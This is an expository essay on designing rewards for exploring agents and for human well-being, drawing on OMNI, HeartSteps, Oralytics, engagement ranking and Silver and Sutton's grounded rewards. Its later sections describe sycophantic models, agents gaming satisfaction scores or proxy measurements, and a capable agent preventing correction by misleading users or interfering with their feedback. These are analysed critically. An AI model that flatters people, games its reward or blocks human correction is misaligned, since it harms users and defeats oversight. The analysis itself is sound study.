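People can't rate everything an agent might try, so *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to predict what they would find interesting. The agent played a simple survival game with a long list of possible tasks, to which the researchers had added dull variations, such as collecting slightly more of the same material, and practically impossible tasks. Selecting tasks by learning progress, or how much the agent was improving at them, ruled out the impossible ones but not the dull ones, because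 the agent could always improve a little at collecting more wood. Given what the agent could already do, the language model picked out tasks that seemed worthwhile. With both filters, the agent learned more of the worthwhile tasks than with learning progress alone.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to invent tasks for a simulated robot, such as crossing a moving bridge, instead of choosing them from a fixed list. The model writes the code for each task's environment and reward. It then compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. The robot trains on the remaining tasks, and the model uses its successes and failures to invent new ones. The system produced more varied tasks with the record of earlier tasks and the interest filter than without them.

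Learning progress can't show whether a task is interesting, so both systems get that judgement from a model trained on what people have written. This probably works well for telling a new skill from collecting more wood, since almost everybody would agree on the difference. It is less likely to work for a discovery that doesn't resemble anything people have written about. An agent that trains on the model's judgement for long enough may also find tasks that sound interesting but aren't.

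### Exploring with sound designers

Synthesisers have dozens of settings that interact in ways even professionals find hard to predict. In *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration*, Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues (2019) built an agent that moves through these settings while a sound designer listens and presses a key for "good" or "bad". They question the usual assumption that feedback teaches an agent an optimal behaviour, because when a person is exploring, it is unclear whether an optimal behaviour can be defined "or even exists".

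Their first version used a standard learning algorithm to control 12 settings with three levels each, which gives 531,441 combinations. Four experts each tried three agents for five to ten minutes. One agent always took the action with the best feedback so far, one did so half the time, and one moved at random and ignored feedback. Three of the four experts couldn't tell the agents apart. They liked being able to forget the controls and listen, but complained that the agent kept going in directions they had repeatedly rejected.

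They also didn't follow the instructions to reward changes that brought them closer to a sound they enjoyed. One expert used the "bad" key to mean "change the sound", and another sometimes pressed a key just to see what would happen. An algorithm that treats these key presses as ratings against a fixed goal will misinterpret them.

The second version, the Co-Explorer, controlled 10 settings with 100 levels each. It used a neural-network version of TAMER, which predicts the person's next score rather than the sum of future scores. A bonus based on pseudo-counts led the agent towards unfamiliar sounds. Users could rate either the agent's direction or a whole region of sounds. They could also go back to an earlier sound, jump to an unexplored region, take over the controls, or erase everything the agent had learned.

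Twelve professionals tried the agent in a workshop. In the first task, they had 25 minutes to explore a set of sounds and then picked five that represented its range. They let the agent run by itself for an average of 13 of those minutes. All of them found the jump to an unexplored region useful. The number of times each participant rated the agent's direction ranged from 54 to 1,489. One participant found it hard to judge sounds "without a context", and another didn't feel that the agent was contributing.

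Participants found the agent easier to work with in the second task, which was to create sounds to suit four pictures. Some used it to produce variations on sounds they had already chosen. Others let it lead, and one said he had let himself be "pushed around" more than in his usual work. Four participants never erased the agent's memory, while three did so whenever they moved to a picture with a different atmosphere.

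The workshop had no comparison group, and Scurto and colleagues say they know of no way to measure how well such an agent learns from someone who is exploring. In a separate study, they found that guiding an agent supported users' creativity better than ordinary controls did. The workshop is more useful as evidence about feedback. Participants said that giving feedback felt more intuitive once they had a creative goal, even though no single sound was best for a picture. What they liked seems to have depended on their purpose, which could change several times in half an hour.

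The sound designers could also hear each result immediately and undo it with a key. Someone evaluating a cave explorer may wait weeks for a report, and can't return any bats the explorer has driven out.

### Agents that choose their own goals

A language-model agent can write its next goal in plain words, so a designer can read and comment on the goal before the agent starts. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, a folder of files, a long-term memory, and instructions to be curious and set its own tasks. The model solved the tasks well but chose them badly. Over many runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, and several programs to test for perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in the text such models learn from. It often reread the same files, and if it failed to record that it had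 finished a task, it set itself the same task in the next run.

When the researchers asked for something more novel, the agent chose better tasks in its next run. But it didn't save their comments in its memory, so the improvement soon disappeared. Nachkov and colleagues think that training models to choose tasks and manage their memory could fix these problems. This seems plausible, since nobody had trained this model to do either. But they only observed one small model informally, so their study provides little evidence about what the best agents of late 2026 would choose.

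Choosing what to explore is a different skill from finding one's way in an unfamiliar environment. ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures the second skill. It puts an AI model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. The model has to work out both by trying things, and its score depends on how efficiently it acts.

Each game has a goal that its designers chose but don't reveal, so a model that does well can explore efficiently to find and reach that goal. An unmapped cave has no hidden goal, so a designer who sends the same model there still has to tell it, after each expedition, which of its discoveries she valued.

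## Human well-being as a mission

When an evaluator scores how her own life is going, nobody can check her score the way a surveyor can check her score for a cave map by walking the passages. She is reporting from memory on feelings that only she had, and the agent may have been influencing her mood, standards and tastes all along. To test whether her standards have risen, the designer can't mix old weeks in with new ones for her to score, because she can't relive the old weeks.

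Her liking can also relate to her well-being in different ways. Enjoying a concert is part of what makes it good for her. Liking a diet helps her stick to it, but doesn't make it a good diet. Liking a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with her sister may have nothing to do with whether the advice ends the quarrel. She might give all three a 9, and a reward model would score them equally.

People can't repeat a life decision to see how the alternative would have turned out, but comparing many people can partly make up for this. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2021) invited people who were undecided about a choice, such as whether to quit a job, to let an online coin toss decide. People whose coin came up for a change were more likely to make one, and on average they were happier six months later. Because the result was random, this is better evidence than a comparison between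 people who left their jobs and people who stayed. But people willing to toss a coin over a job aren't typical, participants reported their own happiness, and an average doesn't show whether any particular person chose well.

### Three accounts of well-being

What a score is evidence of depends on what well-being is. Philosophers disagree about that, and their accounts call for different kinds of feedback.

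If well-being consists of pleasant experience, the best feedback is a rating of how somebody feels right now, repeated many times. Psychologists collect such ratings by messaging people at random moments of the day. This account is convenient for a designer because it makes a person's total well-being a sum of momentary scores, which is what a reinforcement-learning agent maximises. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to the account by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. An agent that maximised momentary ratings would plug people in, but Nozick argued that we would have reasons not to plug in for life, because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them.

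On another view, a life goes well if the person living it is satisfied with it as a whole. The feedback is then an occasional overall judgement. A common questionnaire, the Satisfaction With Life Scale, asks people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". Someone who spent an exhausting year looking after a parent may have rated most days low and still be glad of the year. But one score every few months gives an agent very little to learn from. People can also be satisfied because they have stopped hoping for anything better, so an agent could raise the score by lowering their expectations.

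On a third account, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, such as health, knowledge and friendship. The feedback is then a set of measurements, such as blood pressure, exam results or time spent with friends. These don't rely on people's reports of how they feel, which can vary with memory and mood. But somebody has to choose which goods to include and how much weight to give each, and the goods may not be comparable. Each measurement is also only a proxy. Time spent with friends, for example, includes time spent arguing, so it is an imperfect measure of friendship.

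Reinforcement learning cannot settle which account of well-being is right. A cautious designer might collect all three kinds of feedback and look for cases where they conflict, which can happen even for a minute and a half of mild pain.

### Ninety seconds of cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put their hands in cold water. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the researchers warmed the water by about a degree. It still hurt, but less for most students. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two chose the long one.

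During each trial, the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average rating was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. By the end of the long trial, it had fallen by 2.65, to about 5.7. The long trial therefore contained all the discomfort of the short one, plus another half-minute of milder discomfort.

Summed momentary scores can't reproduce the students' choice. Let $d_t$ be the discomfort at second $t$, and let $r(d)$ be any reward that is higher when discomfort is lower. Give each second a positive weight $w_t$, which could be a discount. To compare equal lengths of time, count the same 90 seconds in both cases, so that a student in the short trial spends the last 30 with his hand out of the water. If the first 60 seconds are identical, then

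$$\sum_{t=1}^{90} w_t\, r(d_t^{\text{long}}) - \sum_{t=1}^{90} w_t\, r(d_t^{\text{short}}) = \sum_{t=61}^{90} w_t\left[r(d_t^{\text{long}}) - r(0)\right] < 0$$

The right-hand side is negative because pain is worse than no pain. No discount or rescaling of the dial can change the sign, so an agent that maximised the sum would always choose the short trial.

A much simpler formula does fit the choice. Kahneman and colleagues had found in earlier studies that people's later judgement of an unpleasant episode is close to an average of its worst moment and its last. If we take the readings at 60 seconds as the worst, this average is about 8.4 for the short trial and $(8.34 + 5.69)/2 \approx 7.0$ for the long one. (A reward can express this rule if the agent remembers the worst moment so far, much as it had to remember which rooms it had visited.)

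The details support this explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points at the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. On average, the students correctly judged that the long trial had lasted longer, but this had little effect on their choice. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

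Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down. Their view is convincing for cold water but less so for a holiday or a year abroad, which people may remember with pleasure for decades. On the second account of well-being, that later judgement may be what matters. The experiment involved only minor pain, and the researchers allow that duration may count when an episode is far longer or shorter than people expect. But in one of their earlier studies, the length of a colonoscopy made no significant difference to patients' later ratings, although it ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

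A weekly rating is also a judgement made afterwards. If a person rates each week on Sunday evening, an agent can raise her ratings by saving anything pleasant for Sunday afternoon. An agent that learned from ratings she gave moment by moment would have no reason to do this, but she might look back less fondly on the weeks it arranged.

### A walking app

Designers of health apps have tried measurements on a small scale. HeartSteps, a phone app, encourages people to walk by sending suggestions suited to their situation. Researchers have run four trials of it since 2015, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026). The paper uses data from earlier trials to simulate users for planning the next one.

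The first trial had no learning agent. For six weeks, 37 inactive adults received suggestions at randomly chosen times. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* reports that a suggestion increased the average step count by 24%, but that the effect didn't last for the whole trial.

The second version learned when to send suggestions to people with mildly raised blood pressure. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes its reward as the logarithm of the number of steps a person took in the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000. Suggestions tend to help at first and do harm later, as people get used to them or tired of them, so an agent that looked only half an hour ahead would send too many. But an agent that planned further ahead would need much more data than one person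 could provide before losing interest.

The designers compromised by having the app keep track of a person's recent "dosage" of suggestions:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the app has just sent a suggestion} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With five decisions a day, the effect of one suggestion on the dosage halves in a little under three days. The app estimates how much another suggestion would reduce later walking at the current dosage, and tends to send one only if it expects a larger increase in walking over the next half-hour. Whenever a suggestion is possible, the app sends it with a probability between 10% and 80%. Like Levitt's coin toss, this leaves decisions partly to chance, but they are small enough that people don't mind. The randomness keeps the app learning and lets researchers compare similar moments with and without a suggestion.

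The designers have replaced the reward for a planned fifth trial. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) defines the new reward as a person's daily commitment to being active, which the app measures with surveys. Steps are now only a means of raising that commitment. The change fits the app's aim, which *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes as helping people sustain physical activity as well as increase it. People who walk only because the app prompts them may stop when the trial ends.

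The new reward depends on what people report about themselves, but an agent that keeps asking people how they are may make them feel worse. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) treats each request for a measurement as an action that may lower the person's later commitment. In simulations based on HeartSteps, never asking worked best in some cases, and letting the algorithm choose when to ask worked better in others.

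### An app for brushing teeth

Oralytics is a similar app for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, it decides whether to send a message before the user's usual brushing time, and an electronic toothbrush records what happens. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the quality of a brushing session as

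$$Q = \min(B - P,\; 180)$$

where $B$ is the number of seconds spent brushing and $P$ is the number spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, and the limit of 180 stops the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for ever.

Like TAMER, the Oralytics algorithm looks only at the next score. Its designers believed that a message could never make the next session worse, so an algorithm that received $Q$ as its reward would have little reason to hold back. They therefore used $R = Q - C$, where $C$ is a cost for sending messages too often:

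- a message costs $\xi_1$ if the user has recently been brushing well and has received messages more than about half the time;
- it costs a further $\xi_2$ if the user has received messages more than about 80% of the time, however well she brushes.

Suppose both costs are 20 seconds, and a good brusher receives a message and then brushes for 130 seconds, 10 of them too hard, so the quality $Q$ is 120. The reward is 100 if she has been getting messages 60% of the time, and 80 if she has been getting them 90% of the time. The researchers still judged the algorithm by $Q$ alone. They added the cost to make a short-sighted learner behave more like a far-sighted one.

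The first trial with this algorithm ran from September 2023 to July 2024, and 79 people took part for 70 days each. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed the 72 whose data survived a technical fault in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. To check whether the algorithm had learned anything, they used a method that *Did we personalize?* (2023) had applied to 91 HeartSteps users. They picked a situation, simulated the trial 500 times assuming that messages made no difference in that situation, and checked how often the algorithm still appeared to have learned something.

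By this test, the algorithm had learned that messages helped in the evening if a person had been brushing badly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that messages didn't help in the morning if the person had been brushing almost long enough, had received more messages and had opened the app. In a third situation, it also appeared to have learned that messages helped, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

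The algorithm used one policy for everybody, although its designers expected people to respond differently. In simulations based on the trial, this gave an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 when each person had a separate policy. The difference is tiny, but it means 140 decisions per person were too few for separate policies to do better than a shared one. An agent that advises people on their careers would have far fewer decisions per person to learn from, so it would have to rely even more on what worked for others.

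Trella and colleagues left the main health results to a later paper, so their analysis shows that the algorithm learned but not how much it helped. A randomised trial with 230 people should give a clearer answer. Tundra Space's trial listing, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, gives its dates as January 2026 to September 2027. Everyone in the trial gets the toothbrush and a recording app, but only one group gets the coaching, according to Biotech Hunter's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*.

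Live systems also go wrong in more ordinary ways. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Oralytics sent some people blank message schedules, and how a similar app, MiWaves, gave one participant the prompt it had chosen for another. Both apps had backup plans for crashes, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to send a message. The researchers also monitor for anyone getting an unreasonable number of messages. This monitoring can show that an app is doing what its designers intended, but not that their intentions are good for people.

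Dentists have largely settled how people should brush their teeth, so the only open-ended part of a toothbrushing mission is how to get people to do it. A mission to improve people's evenings online is more open-ended, because nobody can prescribe the best way to spend them.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies mostly rank posts by engagement, which means predicting what each user will click on, reply to or share. Engagement is very easy feedback to collect, because users give it without anyone asking. But it is a poor guide to what they like, since people also look at things they don't like.

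*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm picked for about 800 users in early 2023 with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Each user answered questions about both sets of posts. Of the political posts, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones. The algorithm's political posts also left users feeling worse about the other political side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political ones.

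The researchers then ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also show people more of what their own side thinks. Someone who wants a pleasant evening would probably judge that trade-off differently from someone who wants to understand her opponents.

The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference diverge. It is weaker evidence about well-being, because a person's opinion of twenty posts doesn't show how a year of such posts would affect her. Stated preferences can also mislead. For example, people may subscribe to a serious magazine and never open it.

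### Advice that gets a thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The company started withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes that may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on the preferences users stated by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

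The update had done well in automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. This is one company's explanation of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, but it shows that users in a trial can like a model that its makers soon regard as bad for them.

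Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with about 1,600 people, participants got advice from either a flattering model or one that flattered less. In one experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. The flattering advice left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up. People also rated this advice as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

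People were assigned to the models at random, so the flattery must have caused these differences. The experiments measured what people intended to do about their quarrels, which isn't always what they do. Even so, the result is serious for any method that uses ratings as a reward, because the ratings favoured the worse advice. Some of the harm also falls on someone who never rates the conversation, such as the sister on the other side of the quarrel.

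The long-term effects of chatbots are harder to establish. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or unrestricted conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier at the end, to depend on it more and to spend less time with other people. At first the voices seemed better for loneliness than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

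However, the researchers didn't randomise how much time people spent, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to chatbots more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier. Time spent is still a bad reward for a well-being agent, because the agent would be maximising something correlated with loneliness, whichever caused the other.

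### Measurements, corrected by satisfaction

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose that agents should learn less from people's opinions of their suggestions and more from the results of following them. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. They argue that judging in advance limits the agent to ideas the judges already appreciate. If an agent gives advice about a quarrel between sisters, a thumbs-up for the advice is a judgement in advance, and whether the sisters are speaking a month later is a consequence.

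In their main example, a user states a goal such as "improve my fitness". A neural network then computes a reward from measurements such as her heart rate, sleep and steps. From time to time she reports how satisfied she is, and her answers adjust the network. A simplified version, with a weight for each measurement, would be

$$r_w = w_1 \times \text{heart health} + w_2 \times \text{sleep} + w_3 \times \text{steps}$$

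The agent finds a policy $\pi_w$ that maximizes the reward $r_w$, while a slower process looks for the weights $w$ that maximize the user's satisfaction with $\pi_w$. If the weight on steps is too high, the agent may wake her at five every morning for a walk. When she complains, the slower process raises the weight on sleep.

This combines two accounts of well-being. Measurements provide a reward every day, which occasional ratings can't, but they can't determine how much each measurement matters, so the ratings do that. The history of HeartSteps looks like a slow version of the same process. Its designers began with steps, then allowed for the burden of too many suggestions, and later switched to commitment. But people made each change between trials, after studying the data, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* argues that such changes need human oversight.

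Silver and Sutton offer a sketch without an experiment, and there is little related evidence from language models. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* reported no known live study, as of January 2026, in which a language model reasoned about which of a fixed set of interventions to give real people. It noted chatbots that worked as health coaches or therapists, but these weren't designed to improve long-term outcomes through such reasoning.

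The main difficulty with the proposal is that an agent can raise satisfaction, like other scores, in the wrong way. A fitness agent could set easy targets, praise the user for meeting them and persuade her that she is doing wonderfully. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the agent doesn't aim at her satisfaction. If some weights produce a flattering coach and others an honest one, the process that adjusts the weights will favour the flattering coach for as long as she is more satisfied with it.

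Adjusting the weights also helps only if some set of weights leads to good behaviour. Drugs can slow a heart, sedatives can lengthen sleep, and a wristband will count steps if its owner waves her arm, all without necessarily improving her well-being. Combining the measurements makes each trick less attractive, since someone on sedatives, for example, walks less. But a capable agent may find a way to improve all three measurements that the designer never anticipated, and each measurement the designer adds is another one to exploit.

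How much this matters depends on how capable the agent is. If it is weak, the user will probably notice that something is wrong, complain and get better weights. Designers already work this way, as Sutton and Barto describe. A much more capable agent might foresee her complaint and prevent the correction by misleading her, changing what she wants or interfering with her feedback. Success with today's fitness coaches would therefore be weak evidence that the method will keep working as agents become more capable.

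Silver and Sutton accept that agents of this kind increase some risks, since they act for long periods with fewer chances for people to step in. One of their three reasons for thinking that learning from experience may also make agents safer is that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, for instance in a pandemic, and can change its behaviour if it notices that people are worried or distressed. This is an advantage over a fixed program. But an agent that learns to avoid signs of distress could do so either by causing less distress or by interacting only with people who hide their feelings.

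Their second reason is that people can correct a bad reward function gradually, just as they adjust the goals they set for each other when they see somebody exploiting those goals. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Gradual correction works well for mistakes that show up early and can be undone, such as a bad walking schedule, but badly for those that are hard to reverse, such as the sale of the user's house.

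Finally, they point out that experience in the physical world takes time. A new drug needs trials, however clever its designer, and such delays may slow down AI systems that improve themselves. When the mission is human well-being, these delays also slow the correction of mistakes. An agent that advises people to leave comfortable jobs may need ten years to learn that this advice was bad, and will keep giving it to others in the meantime.
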